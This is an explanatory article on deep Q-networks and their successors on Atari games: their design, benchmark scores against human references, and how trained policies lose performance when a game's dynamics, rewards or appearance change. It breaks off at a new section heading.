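# Model-free deep reinforcement learning on Atari games and how its policies fail when the game changes

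## Reinforcement learning, the Atari games and what counts as a new situation

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network with several layers turns what the program observes into a decision. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) at DeepMind trained a network on seven games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. The network received only the screen image and the score, and it outplayed an expert human on three of the games. Atari games then became the field's most common test.

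Scores rose steeply in the following years, but a high score was a poor predictor of how well an agent would handle changes to its task. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, concluded that the usual testing method had led to agents that do badly on even slightly adjusted versions of their tasks. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, found large drops in performance even when they made Atari games easier.

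### States, actions and values

In Freeway, one of the simplest Atari games, the player guides a chicken up the screen across several lanes of traffic. Each crossing scores a point and puts the chicken back at the bottom. A collision with a car knocks it down a lane. The game ends when time runs out.

The program that plays the game is the agent. At each step t it picks an action Aₜ (up, down or stay still) and receives a reward Rₜ₊₁, which in Freeway is 1 for a completed crossing and 0 otherwise. The state Sₜ is everything about the game that affects what happens next, including the positions of the chicken and the cars, the speed of each car and the time remaining. The dynamics, p(s′ | s, a), give the probability that state s′ follows when the agent takes action a in state s. The reward function, r(s, a, s′), gives the reward for that step. These two functions and the sets of possible states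 and actions form a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on the earlier history.

An Atari agent sees only the screen, not the full state of the game. A single frame of Freeway shows where the cars are but not how fast they move. Mnih and colleagues therefore gave their network the last four frames together.

A good action in Freeway may pay off only seconds later, so the agent needs a measure that looks ahead. The discounted return adds up future rewards and gives later ones less weight:

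Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, set it to 0.99 and had their agent choose an action every four frames, or fifteen times a second. With this discount factor, a point that arrives 100 choices (almost seven seconds) later counts for about 0.37 of a point now.

A policy π is the agent's rule for acting: π(a | s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s. The Q-value of an action is the return to expect from taking that action now and following the policy afterwards:

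Q(s, a) = E[ Gₜ | Sₜ = s, Aₜ = a, then follow π ]

Here E stands for the average over all chance events. Suppose a car is about to pass just above the chicken. If the agent waits, the chicken gets across on the tenth action. If it moves up at once, the car knocks the chicken back and it gets across on the thirtieth. Counting only this one crossing, waiting has a value of 0.99⁹, or about 0.91, and moving up has a value of 0.99²⁹, or about 0.75. An agent with accurate Q-values waits because that action has the highest value, and it needs no further reasoning about traffic.

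The Q-values of the best possible policy, written Q*, obey a relation known as the Bellman equation:

Q*(s, a) = E[ r + γ maxₐ′ Q*(s′, a′) ]

In words, the value of an action is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the state that follows. A learner can therefore use its estimate for the next moment of play to improve its estimate for the current one, without waiting for the game to end. The deep Q-network (DQN) of Mnih and colleagues is a neural network that learns this way to estimate the value of every action from the screen.

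Researchers judge a trained agent by its undiscounted score over a whole game, but Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) noted in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that agents generally score better when they learn from discounted rewards. They also warned that in some games an agent can score points by repeatedly collecting small rewards while ignoring what a human player would consider the goal.

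### The Arcade Learning Environment

Almost all of this work runs on the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), which Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) built on an open-source emulator that reproduces the Atari 2600 on a modern computer. ALE passes joystick moves to the game and returns the screen, the change in score and whether the game has ended. The screen is 160 pixels wide and 210 high, with 128 colours, and the console draws it 60 times a second. There are 18 possible actions, though many games use fewer: nine joystick positions, each with or without the button.

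The Atari 2600 has 128 bytes of working memory. According to Machado and colleagues, those bytes and the joystick input are enough to predict what the console will do next. The small memory later helped people alter the games, because a single byte may hold the colour of a car or the position of a paddle.

Commercial games appealed to Bellemare and colleagues because independent designers had made them to entertain people. A researcher who designs both the learning program and its test can unintentionally build a test that suits the program. Atari's games also range from shooters and sports to puzzles and adventures, and the emulator could run them at up to 6,000 frames a second, a hundred times the console's own speed.

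ALE can also save and restore the state of a game, which makes it possible to compare model-free and model-based methods. A model-free method, such as DQN, learns values or actions directly from experience without learning to predict how the game will unfold. A model-based method has or learns a model that makes such predictions, and uses it to compare possible futures. Bellemare and colleagues used the emulator itself as a perfect model. Their better search program scored 5,132 in the submarine game Seaquest, against 665 for their best learning agent, but it needed about 15 seconds of computing for each move. If a rule changes, a program that searches in the emulator of the altered game takes the change into account at once, while a model-free policy keeps acting on values it learned under the old rule. A *learned* model would also be out of date until new experience corrected it.

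### Scores against a human reference

Points in different games are not comparable. Thirty is an excellent result in Freeway and close to nothing in Seaquest. DeepMind's researchers therefore rescaled each score, as Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, explained:

human-normalised score = 100 × (agent − random) / (human − random)

The normalized score sets random play at 0% and a professional games tester at 100%. In Freeway, random play averaged 0 crossings, the tester averaged 29.6 and DQN averaged 30.3, so DQN's normalized score is 100 × (30.3 − 0) / (29.6 − 0), or about 102%.

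The 100% mark is one tester's result under particular conditions, and the percentage depends on that result. In Boxing, van Hasselt and colleagues used a human score of 4.3, which puts DQN at 1,708%. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) lists a human score of 12.1 for the same game in its comparison table, which would put the same DQN result at about 598%. Games like this also distort averages. Across 49 games, DQN had a mean of 241% but a median of 93.5%. Whichever human score is used, the percentage measures play only in the original game.

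### Two meanings of "general"

Bellemare and colleagues presented ALE as a test of a learning method's general competency. They tuned their methods on five games, including Freeway, and then tried them on fifty others picked largely at random. They were following the standard machine learning rule that one should not test a system on the data used to build it, but they applied it only to the design of the algorithm. On each of the fifty new games, an agent started from scratch, trained for 5,000 rounds of play and was then evaluated on 500 more rounds of the same game.

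Van Hasselt and colleagues at DeepMind described their aim as a single algorithm, with fixed settings, that learns each game separately. When such an algorithm succeeds on 49 games, it produces 49 trained networks, each of which has only had to play one game. That is an achievement, since nobody had to write rules for Freeway or Boxing.

A trained policy can itself be general if it copes with changes to its game. In *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) observed that, from a human point of view, going up while avoiding the cars is a sound plan in every version of Freeway. They asked whether the network learns that plan or something that works only with the traffic it trained on. The normal Atari procedure cannot answer this question because, as Kirk and colleagues pointed out, it evaluates each policy on exactly the environment in which it trained.

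An agent meets unfamiliar screens even within a single game, so it may generalise to some extent there. The original ALE did not guarantee this. Machado and colleagues noted that each game began in the same state and that the same actions always had the same results. An agent could therefore, in principle, get a high score by memorising a sequence of joystick moves.

### Ways in which a game can change

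A distribution shift is a difference between the situations that an agent meets in training and those that it meets in testing. The term is broad, and it helps to ask which part of the game has changed. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, do this by writing one step of play as a product of separate probabilities, where o is what the agent observes:

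p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′)

A shift occurs when at least one factor changes for reasons other than the agent's own learning. This gives five kinds of change for Atari games. Several examples below come from *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024), which alters games by overwriting the console's memory while they run.

- **Starting state.** The rules stay the same, but play begins somewhere else. Van Hasselt and colleagues started their agents from 100 points sampled from a human expert's play, a test that they took from Nair, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015), in *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*.
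- **Dynamics.** The same action in the same state leads to something different. Delfosse and colleagues gave all the cars in Freeway the same speed, so that they travel in line.
- **Reward.** The game plays as before, but the points change. In Kangaroo, where a mother kangaroo climbs towards her joey, one can lower the reward for punching monkeys and raise the reward for reaching the joey.
- **Observation.** The game is the same underneath and looks different. Setting ten memory cells in Freeway to zero turns every car black.
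- **Execution of actions.** The agent chooses one move and the game carries out another. Under the "sticky actions" rule of Machado and colleagues, the emulator sometimes repeats the agent's previous action in place of the new one.

The borders between these categories are partly a matter of convention. Wibowo and colleagues count random disturbances to a chosen action as a change of dynamics, but put changes in how the policy itself runs, such as lower numerical precision, in a separate category. They also treat a fixed change of colour as part of the starting state. In Freeway, a car's colour affects neither its movement nor the score, so a player would more naturally call a new colour a change in what one sees.

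Real variants of a game often combine several kinds of change. One of Freeway's built-in modes adds buses, puts more vehicles in some lanes and speeds up every vehicle, so a fall in score has no single obvious cause. Even a change only to the dynamics alters the images the network receives. When all the cars travel in line, for example, every pixel has a familiar colour, but that arrangement may never have appeared in training.

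### Measuring the drop

The simplest test of a trained policy is zero-shot: researchers fix the policy, place it in the variant and allow no further learning. The drop in return is then

drop = R(π, training game) − R(π, variant)

where R is the average return of policy π, in practice usually its average score. Kirk and colleagues call this the generalisation gap. Delfosse and colleagues provide a case from Freeway. They trained agents with PPO, another model-free algorithm, and averaged the results of three training runs. The agents made 31.4 crossings in the ordinary game and 20.4 when all the cars had the same speed. The drop is 11.0 crossings, or 35% of the original score.

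To check whether the drop simply meant that the new traffic was harder to cross, Delfosse and colleagues trained other PPO agents on the altered traffic from the start. These agents averaged 29.1 crossings. By that comparison, only about two of the eleven lost crossings reflect a harder game, and the same algorithm could have made the other nine or so if it had trained on the altered traffic.

The drop can also mislead because a policy that plays at random in both versions may show no drop, and a drop in points means little if the variant awards points on a different scale. A percentage drop is not meaningful where the original score can be zero or negative, as in Pong, where random play averages −20.7. Kirk and colleagues recommend looking first at the score on the variant and using the drop as a supplement.

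## The deep Q-network, 2013 to 2015

DQN combined Q-learning, an established reinforcement learning algorithm, with a neural network. Similar combinations had often failed, and much of DQN's design is meant to prevent the same failures.

### Why Q-learning with neural networks looked unstable

Q-learning updates one estimate at a time. When the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, the algorithm computes the target r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) and moves Q(s, a) a small step towards it. Brunskill (2022) explains in *Lecture 6* of a Stanford course that the estimates converge on the optimal values Q* if a table holds a separate entry for every pair of state and action. A table is unworkable for Atari games because the console's 128 bytes of memory have about 10³⁰⁸ possible settings, and an agent with a table learns nothing about a state until it reaches that state.

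A neural network replaces the table with a formula. It uses its weights, θ, to compute estimates Q(s, a; θ) from a screen, so it can give sensible values to screens it has never received. But adjusting the weights for one screen also changes the estimates for others, including those used to compute the targets.

A toy case shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a learner uses a single weight w to estimate the values of two successive states, as w for the earlier state and 2w for the later one. There is no reward, so both true values are 0. With γ = 0.99, the target for the earlier state is 0.99 × 2w, or 1.98w, which exceeds the estimate whenever w is positive. Raising w towards the target also raises the target. If w starts at 1 and each update closes a tenth of the gap, w passes 11,000 after 100 updates. Training on the later state too would pull w back down, so the outcome depends on which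 moments of play the learner trains on.

One famous success was TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that learned largely by playing against itself. It reached a superhuman level with a small neural network and a method similar to Q-learning. According to the history in Mnih and colleagues' 2013 paper, attempts to repeat this in chess, Go and checkers were less successful, and many researchers concluded that backgammon was a special case, perhaps because the dice helped the program explore. Baird in 1995 and Tsitsiklis and Van Roy in 1997 showed that methods of this kind could diverge, meaning that the estimates grow without bound, as in the toy case. Most of the field turned to linear methods, which add up weighted features of the state and have better convergence guarantees.

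*Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015) traced the instability to three causes. Successive frames are nearly identical, so a run of updates fits the network to the last few seconds of play. A small change in the Q-values can also change which action has the highest value, and therefore what data the agent collects. If that action becomes "left", the agent soon collects mostly screens from the left-hand side. Finally, each update changes the targets, because they are computed from the same weights.

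### From the screen to a joystick move

DQN first simplifies the picture. The 2015 version takes each pixel's maximum value over the current and previous frames. This removes flicker, which occurred because the console could show only a few moving objects at once, so some games drew half of them on even frames and half on odd ones. The program then keeps only the brightness and shrinks the image to 84 by 84 pixels. The network's input is the four most recent processed frames, or 28,224 numbers.

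The agent chooses an action on every fourth frame and repeats it on the frames between. Running the emulator takes far less computing than running the network, so the agent can play roughly four times as many games in the same time. The 2013 version used every third frame for Space Invaders, because the lasers blinked at a rate that made them invisible on every fourth frame. The 2015 version, which combined neighbouring frames, used every fourth frame for all games.

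The first layers of the network are convolutional. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, or filters, across the image and records how strongly each patch matches each filter. A filter keeps the same weights everywhere, so one that responds to a bullet does so wherever the bullet appears. The 2015 network has three such layers:

- 32 filters of 8 × 8 pixels, moving 4 pixels at a time, which produce 32 maps of 20 × 20 numbers
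- 64 filters of 4 × 4, moving 2 at a time, which produce 64 maps of 9 × 9
- 64 filters of 3 × 3, moving 1 at a time, which produce 64 maps of 7 × 7

A fully connected layer of 512 units then combines all 3,136 numbers from the last set of maps. After each of these layers, a function sets negative numbers to zero. The 2013 network was smaller, with two convolutional layers and a fully connected layer of 256 units.

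The 2015 network has about 1.7 million weights when all 18 actions are available, and about 95% of them are in the fully connected layer. That layer has separate weights for each position in each feature map, so the network can learn that a bullet matters more in one place than in another. However, its structure does not force it to respond the same way when a familiar scene appears elsewhere on the screen.

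DQN's last layer outputs one Q-value for each available action, so the network computes all the values in a single pass. Some earlier designs took the action as part of the input and had to run the network once per action.

DQN follows an ε-greedy rule, picking a random action with probability ε and otherwise the action with the highest estimated value. Without the random actions, the agent would be stuck with its early estimates. During training, ε falls from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames and then stays there. In the final evaluation, it is 0.05.

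### Learning from stored play

After each action, the agent stores a record of the screen, the action, the reward and the next screen in a replay memory. This memory holds the latest million records, or about 18.5 hours of play at fifteen actions a second. For each update, the algorithm draws 32 records at random.

This technique, called experience replay, avoids training on runs of nearly identical frames, because a random draw mixes moments from many different games. It also averages the training data over many past versions of the policy, so a sudden preference for "left" does not immediately fill the data with left-hand screens. Each record can be used in many updates, which makes better use of the data. Replay requires an algorithm that can learn from moves an older policy chose. Q-learning can do this because its target uses the best next action, whatever the agent did next. Mnih and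 colleagues acknowledged one limitation in both papers, which is that the random draw gives important moments no extra weight.

Scores vary widely between games, so during training the researchers replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1. This let them use the same learning rate for every game, but it also made a gain of 10 points count the same as a gain of 1,000. The 2015 training procedure also treated the loss of a life as the end of the game. For evaluation, the researchers used the real scores and complete games.

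The main addition of 2015 was a separate target network. This is a copy of the Q-network, with weights θ⁻, that the algorithm uses only to compute targets. The copy stays fixed while the main network learns, and the algorithm refreshes it every 10,000 updates, according to Tan and Brunskill (2018), in *CNNs and Deep Q Learning*. Training then minimises the loss function

L(θ) = E[ ( r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′; θ⁻) − Q(s, a; θ) )² ]

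where E is the average over records (s, a, r, s′) drawn uniformly from the replay memory. In words, the loss is the average squared gap between the target and the current estimate.

Take a record from Freeway in which the chicken moves up and completes a crossing, so r = 1. The numbers here are invented. For the next screen, the target network gives 0.80 for "up", 0.74 for "stay" and 0.70 for "down". The best next value is 0.80, and the update runs as follows:

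- target: 1 + 0.99 × 0.80 = 1.792
- current estimate for "up" in the stored screen: 1.50
- error: 1.792 − 1.50 = 0.292
- squared error: about 0.085

The algorithm now changes the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the squared error. If the step closes a tenth of the gap, the estimate rises to about 1.53. If the game had ended with this crossing, the target would have been just the reward of 1, and the estimate would have fallen. The 2015 version keeps the error between −1 and 1 so that one surprising record cannot change the weights too much.

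The example also shows why the target network helps. The main network uses the same weights for both screens, so raising its estimate for the first may also raise the best value for the second, say from 0.80 to 0.82. If the main network supplied the targets, this target would then rise from 1.792 to about 1.812. Because the target network is a fixed copy, the target stays at 1.792 until the next refresh.

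Neither device removes the bias from taking the maximum over value estimates, which tends to select estimates that are too high. Van Hasselt and colleagues later reduced this bias, and *Rainbow* (2017) combined six extensions of DQN in one agent.

### Seven games in 2013

The 2013 agent trained for 10 million frames on each game, without a target network. All seven games used the same network design and settings, except for frame skipping in Space Invaders. Mnih and colleagues compared the agent's average scores with those of two linear learners, Sarsa and Contingency, and with the median score of an expert human after about two hours of practice on each game.

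| Game | Random play | Sarsa | Contingency | DQN | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 354 | 996 | 1,743 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
| Breakout | 1.2 | 5.2 | 6 | 168 | 31 |
| Enduro | 0 | 129 | 159 | 470 | 368 |
| Pong | −20.4 | −19 | −17 | 20 | −3 |
| Q*bert | 157 | 614 | 960 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| Seaquest | 110 | 665 | 723 | 1,705 | 28,010 |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 271 | 268 | 581 | 3,690 |

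DQN beat both linear learners on all seven games, even though it had to learn to detect objects from greyscale pixels. The linear learners subtracted the background and treated each of the 128 colours as a separate layer. This often comes close to labelling the objects, because many Atari games give each type of object its own colour.

The paper reports that DQN beat earlier methods on six of the seven games. The exception was Space Invaders, where HyperNEAT, a method that evolves neural networks by trial and selection, scored 1,720 in its best game, against 1,075 for DQN's best. HyperNEAT had searched for a single successful sequence of moves, which the original ALE allowed. DQN chose 5% of its actions at random, so it could not rely on a fixed sequence.

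DQN outscored the human expert at Breakout, Enduro and Pong, but the expert scored about ten times as much as DQN at Q*bert and about sixteen times as much at Seaquest. Mnih and colleagues attributed DQN's lower scores to the need for strategies that extend over long stretches of play.

Training was also more stable than earlier work had led people to expect. Scores fluctuated, because a small change in the weights can send the agent into quite different parts of a game. The researchers therefore also tracked the highest Q-value for each screen in a fixed set, averaged over the set. That average rose smoothly, and none of the runs on the seven games diverged, although the method still had no mathematical guarantee of converging.

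### Forty-nine games in 2015

For the *Nature* paper, Mnih and colleagues trained a separate network on each of 49 games. They chose the settings by an informal search on five games (Pong, Breakout, Seaquest, Space Invaders and Beam Rider) and used the same settings for the rest. Each agent trained for 50 million frames. It received only every fourth frame, so this covered 200 million frames of the game, or about 38 days of continuous play. The professional tester practiced each game for about two hours and, like the agent, played without sound.

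DQN outscored the best earlier learning methods on 43 of the 49 games. It reached more than 75% of the tester's normalised score on 29, and that threshold is what the paper meant by a level comparable to a human's. The individual scores, which Liang, Machado and colleagues (2016), in *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning*, list alongside their own, put DQN above the tester on 23 games and between 75% and 100% on another six. These were its three best and three worst games by normalised score:

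| Game | Random play | Human tester | DQN | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video Pinball | 16,257 | 17,298 | 42,684 | about 2,540% |
| Boxing | 0.1 | 4.3 | 71.8 | about 1,710% |
| Breakout | 1.7 | 31.8 | 401.2 | about 1,330% |
| Gravitar | 173 | 2,672 | 306.7 | 5.4% |
| Private Eye | 24.9 | 69,571 | 1,788 | 2.5% |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 4,367 | 0 | 0% |

As in Boxing, a low human score inflates the percentage in Video Pinball, where the tester beat random play by only 1,041 points. The zero in Montezuma's Revenge would be the same whatever the tester scored. Rewards in this adventure game are very rare, and an agent that explores by occasional random moves may never find one to learn from.

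In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of bricks, the agent learned to dig a tunnel at one side of the wall so that the ball could travel through and destroy bricks from behind. The network's Q-value, its estimate of future reward, rose from about 17 to 21 just before the ball broke through, and to more than 23 afterwards. In Pong, all actions had a value of about 0.7 while the ball was still on its way. When the paddle had to go up to meet the ball, the value of "down" fell to −0.9, close to the −1 reward for losing the point. So in the situations it had trained on, the network could distinguish a good move from a bad one some time before the score changed.

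### What replay and the target network contributed

Mnih and colleagues also switched off parts of DQN to measure their effect. They trained each version for 10 million frames at three learning rates and took the highest average score from evaluations made along the way. Brunskill gives rounded results for five games:

| Game | Linear layer with both devices | Deep network alone | With target network | With replay | With both |
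|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 3 | 3 | 10 | 241 | 317 |
| Enduro | 62 | 29 | 141 | 831 | 1,006 |
| River Raid | 2,345 | 1,453 | 2,868 | 4,102 | 7,447 |
| Seaquest | 656 | 275 | 1,003 | 823 | 2,894 |
| Space Invaders | 301 | 302 | 373 | 826 | 1,089 |

Replay helped more than the target network in four of the games, but less in Seaquest. Scores in every game were highest with both. Without either, the deep network scored 3 points in Breakout, barely more than random play, which supports the earlier concern about instability.

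Brunskill remarks that using a deep network alone sometimes made results worse than using a linear one. That comparison is uneven because the linear learner had replay and a target network, which the deep network lacked. When both learners have them, the deep network scores higher in every game, with 317 to 3 in Breakout and 1,089 to 301 in Space Invaders. However, the linear learner had to work directly from pixels, so the result doesn't show how well it would have done with better features.

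### The claim about new situations

The *Nature* paper opens with a broader problem than getting high scores. Mnih and colleagues wrote that an agent in a complex world must form efficient representations of what it senses and use them to "generalize past experience to new situations", as people and animals seem to do. They also wrote that convolutional networks build in robustness to natural changes such as a different viewpoint or scale.

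Their direct evidence came from Space Invaders. They recorded the activity of the network's last hidden layer, the 512 units just before the Q-values, during two hours of play by the agent. They then plotted these recordings with t-SNE, which maps complex data to points on a plane and tends to place similar items close together. Screens that looked alike usually landed near each other, as did some that looked different but had similar expected rewards. For example, the orange bunkers that shelter the player matter little near the end of a level, and the network represented screens from that stage in similar ways even when their bunkers differed.

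The researchers next added screens from 30 minutes of human play to the map. The human and agent screens formed overlapping clusters with a similar structure, and they concluded that the representations generalise to data from policies other than DQN's own. The overlap is relevant evidence because a network that had only stored its own games might have represented a person's screens quite differently. But the researchers also explained the overlap by the agent having passed through sequences of states similar to those in human play. To that extent, the human screens were not new to the network. The map also doesn't measure whether the network would choose good actions from them.

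The scores also provide evidence of generalisation. Each agent played 30 evaluation games, each starting with a random number of idle actions, up to 30 (two seconds). During play, it chose actions at random 5% of the time (ε = 0.05), or about three times every four seconds. These disturbances push the agent off any single memorised path, so it had to handle many slightly different screens to score highly. In their 2013 paper, Mnih and colleagues had already argued that random actions force an agent to generalise across a wide variety of situations.

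All those situations came from the game the network had trained on, so the tests could show that DQN copes with new situations in that game, but not how it would play if the game itself changed.

### Similar scores from fixed features

A high score might mean that the network had discovered useful concepts for each game, or that its general design suits Atari games. Liang and colleagues, in work first posted in 2015, tried to separate these possibilities. They identified three helpful assumptions in DQN's design: a pattern means much the same wherever it appears on the screen, recent frames reveal motion, and small filters fit the small groups of pixels that make up objects in early video games. They then built these assumptions by hand into a fixed set of features and trained a linear learner on them.

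They started from features that record whether a given colour is present in a given tile of the screen. From these they built features that detect pairs of colours at a fixed offset, such as a yellow pixel three tiles below a red one, anywhere on the screen, much as a convolutional filter does. Under the older training rules, the average score in Pong was 4.9 with the new features, compared with −19.2 for the best earlier linear features.

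Liang and colleagues added pairs that link the current screen with the screen five frames earlier to capture motion. With DQN's longer training, this raised the Pong score from 10.9 to 18.9. They then replaced individual pixels with "blobs", connected or nearly connected patches of one colour, as a crude way of detecting objects. The full feature set, Blob-PROST, has about 114.7 million possible features, most of which never occur in a given game. It raised the Breakout score from 15.0 to 46.7 and the Q*bert score from about 3,609 to 6,947, but the Asterix score fell by half, perhaps because the method merged separate objects.

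The learner gives each feature a weight for each action and adds up the weights of the features on the screen. It sets the weights with Sarsa(λ), a relative of Q-learning whose target uses the action the agent actually takes next. The features stay the same in every game, and the learner adjusts only the weights.

Liang and colleagues trained this learner 24 times on each of DQN's 49 games. Its middle-scoring run beat DQN's published score on 21 games, and its best run on 32. In Freeway it averaged 31.5 crossings to DQN's 30.3. The middle-scoring run exceeded 75% of the human score on 20 games, while DQN did so on 29. Liang and colleagues judged their method competitive with DQN but probably slightly worse overall.

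Liang and colleagues could not compare their learner with DQN exactly, partly because of how DQN had been evaluated. Mnih and colleagues had trained one agent per game, evaluated it repeatedly during training and reported results for the best set of weights. A single run cannot show how much results vary between runs, and reporting only the best weights can hide a later collapse. Liang and colleagues saw such collapses in their own learner. In Up 'n Down, many runs improved steadily and then plunged without recovering. They included these collapses when they averaged results from the end of training, so the comparison probably favors DQN somewhat.

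Which learner did better depended on the game. DQN scored 401 in Breakout against an average of 47 for the linear learner, and about 58,000 in Star Gunner against 1,200. Liang and colleagues suggested that DQN was better at predicting how objects move in shooting games and at taking in the whole screen, which the linear learner's features, based on pairs of blobs, cannot do. The linear learner scored several times higher than DQN in Frostbite and Gravitar, and it averaged 778 points in Montezuma's Revenge, where DQN scored zero.

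Liang and colleagues concluded that the general properties of DQN's representations may matter more than the particular features it learns for each game. On this view, the network helped in many games largely by representing the Atari screen in a way that suits most games, which its designers had partly built in. Learning still added a great deal in games such as Breakout and Star Gunner. Liang and colleagues also designed their linear features after DQN had succeeded and after studying why it worked, so the features do not make DQN's achievement any less new.

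Their result weakens the inference from a high score to an understanding of the game. The linear learner crosses the road in Freeway as often as DQN does, using only a weighted sum of coloured patches and the distances between them. Each feature is tied to exact colours, so repainting the cars would disable every feature that refers to the old colour, and the learner would have no trained weights for the new one. DQN takes greyscale input and may have learned something less brittle, but its score in the original game cannot show whether it did.

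## Higher scores and fairer tests, 2015 to today

Researchers quickly improved on DQN's scores after 2015, first by fixing specific weaknesses in the algorithm and later by giving agents far more play to learn from. DQN's median score across 57 games was 79% of the human reference, and by 2020 a single method exceeded 100% in all 57. Meanwhile, other researchers were examining the tests, because a program could do well in the original emulator by repeating a memorised list of joystick moves.

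### Double DQN and overestimated values

DQN's target uses the highest Q-value for the next screen, which is likely to be an overestimate. Van Hasselt and colleagues worked out a simple case in which all m actions have the same true value and the errors in the estimates are independent and uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest one exceeds the true value by an average of (m − 1)/(m + 1), which is 17/19, or about 0.89, for the console's 18 actions.

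The overestimation is harmful because it varies between states. If it were the same everywhere, the actions would keep their ranking. Each inflated value also enters the targets for earlier states, so the error spreads and can make a poor route look better than a good one.

Double DQN uses the main network to choose the next action and the target network to value it:

target = r + γ Q(s′, a*; θ⁻), where a* = argmaxₐ′ Q(s′, a′; θ)

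Here argmax means "the action with the highest value". In the earlier Freeway example, the target network's values were 0.80 for "up" and 0.74 for "stay", which gave DQN a target of 1.792. If the main network gives "stay" the highest value, Double DQN uses the target network's value for "stay", and its target is 1 + 0.99 × 0.74, or about 1.733. A chance overestimate in one network therefore has less effect, unless the other network makes the same error.

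Van Hasselt and colleagues trained DQN and Double DQN on 49 games with identical settings. DQN overestimated its returns in all 49. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, its scores fell as its estimates grew to extreme values. Double DQN raised the median score from 93.5% to 114.7%. It raised the score in Road Runner from 233% to 617%, but lowered the score in Centipede from 63% to 21%.

Double DQN's fix for overestimation is also incomplete, because its target network is an older copy of the main network and shares many of its errors. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) trained two Q-functions instead of one and a copy. Their agent overestimated less than Double DQN and outscored it on 47 of 57 games.

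### The parts of Rainbow

Several other groups changed different parts of DQN between 2015 and 2017. *Rainbow*, by Hessel and colleagues at DeepMind, combined five of these changes with Double DQN.

DQN draws records uniformly from its replay memory, including many whose values it already predicts well. Prioritised replay draws each record with a probability proportional to |error|^ω, where the error is the gap between target and estimate. With Rainbow's ω of 0.5, a record with an error of 0.4 is drawn twice as often as one with an error of 0.1. However, records of chance events can keep large errors, and so keep being drawn, even when there is nothing left to learn from them.

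The dueling network changes the last part of the network. When no car is near the chicken, all three actions in Freeway have almost the same value, yet DQN has to learn each value separately. A dueling network computes one value V for the state and an advantage A for each action, and combines them:

Q(s, a) = V(s) + A(s, a) − (average of A over all actions)

An update to V shifts the estimates for every action at once. The differences between actions can be much smaller than the value they share. Nagarajan, Daley and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions*, cite a Double DQN agent whose Q-values in Seaquest averaged 15, while the gap between its best and second-best actions averaged 0.04. When the gap is that small, a slight change in the estimates can change which action the agent chooses.

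Multi-step learning builds the target from several actual rewards plus an estimate of the rewards that follow. Rainbow uses three steps, so its target is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′), where s′ is the state three actions later. A reward therefore affects the estimates for earlier screens after fewer updates.

C51, a distributional method, predicts the probabilities of different returns, while DQN predicts only their average. An average of 5 might mean a certain 5 or an even chance of 0 and 10. C51 divides the range from −10 to 10 into 51 evenly spaced returns, and for each action the network assigns a probability to each return. To form a target, the algorithm takes the distribution for the best next action, multiplies its returns by γ, adds the reward and spreads the probabilities over the nearest of the 51 returns. Like DQN, C51 picks the action with the highest average return, but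 it learns from a much more detailed target.

Finally, noisy networks replace the occasional random moves of the ε-greedy rule with random noise in some of the network's weights. Training adjusts the strength of the noise, so an agent can keep exploring in some situations after it has settled on an action in others.

*Rainbow* compares the median scores of these agents on 57 games. Each evaluation game started either after up to 30 idle actions or from a point in a human expert's play.

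| Agent | Idle starts | Human starts |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 79% | 68% |
| Double DQN | 117% | 110% |
| Noisy DQN | 118% | 102% |
| Double DQN with prioritised replay | 140% | 128% |
| Double DQN with dueling network | 151% | 117% |
| C51 | 164% | 125% |
| Rainbow | 223% | 153% |

Rainbow took 7 million frames to match the median score that DQN reached after 200 million. That took less than ten hours on one graphics processor. Rainbow improved on earlier agents both in games where they were already strong and in games where they were far below the human reference. Every agent in the table did worse from human starts, and Hessel and colleagues read the size of the drop as a sign of how far an agent had overfitted to its own paths through the game. By that measure Rainbow, with a drop of 70 points, had overfitted the most.

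To find out which parts mattered, the researchers retrained the agent with one part removed at a time. Removing prioritised replay or multi-step learning hurt most, and in each case the full agent beat the reduced one in 53 of 57 games. Removing the distributional part made no visible difference for the first 40 million frames, but then the reduced agent fell behind, mainly in games where scores were near or above human level. Noisy networks raised scores overall but lowered them in some games.

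Removing the dueling network or the double estimator changed the median score little. Hessel and colleagues gave a plausible explanation for the double estimator's small effect. The true returns were often above 10, the highest value the 51 points allow, so Rainbow tended to underestimate them. The cap may already have limited the overestimation that Double DQN is meant to reduce. This ablation measures what a part adds to the other five, which can differ from what it adds to plain DQN.

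Later changes in standard practice can also make an improvement disappear. When Nagarajan, Daley and colleagues trained DQN with a newer optimiser (the procedure that turns errors into weight changes), the dueling network no longer outperformed DQN. They suggested that the dueling network may have helped older versions of DQN more.

### Agents that learn a policy directly

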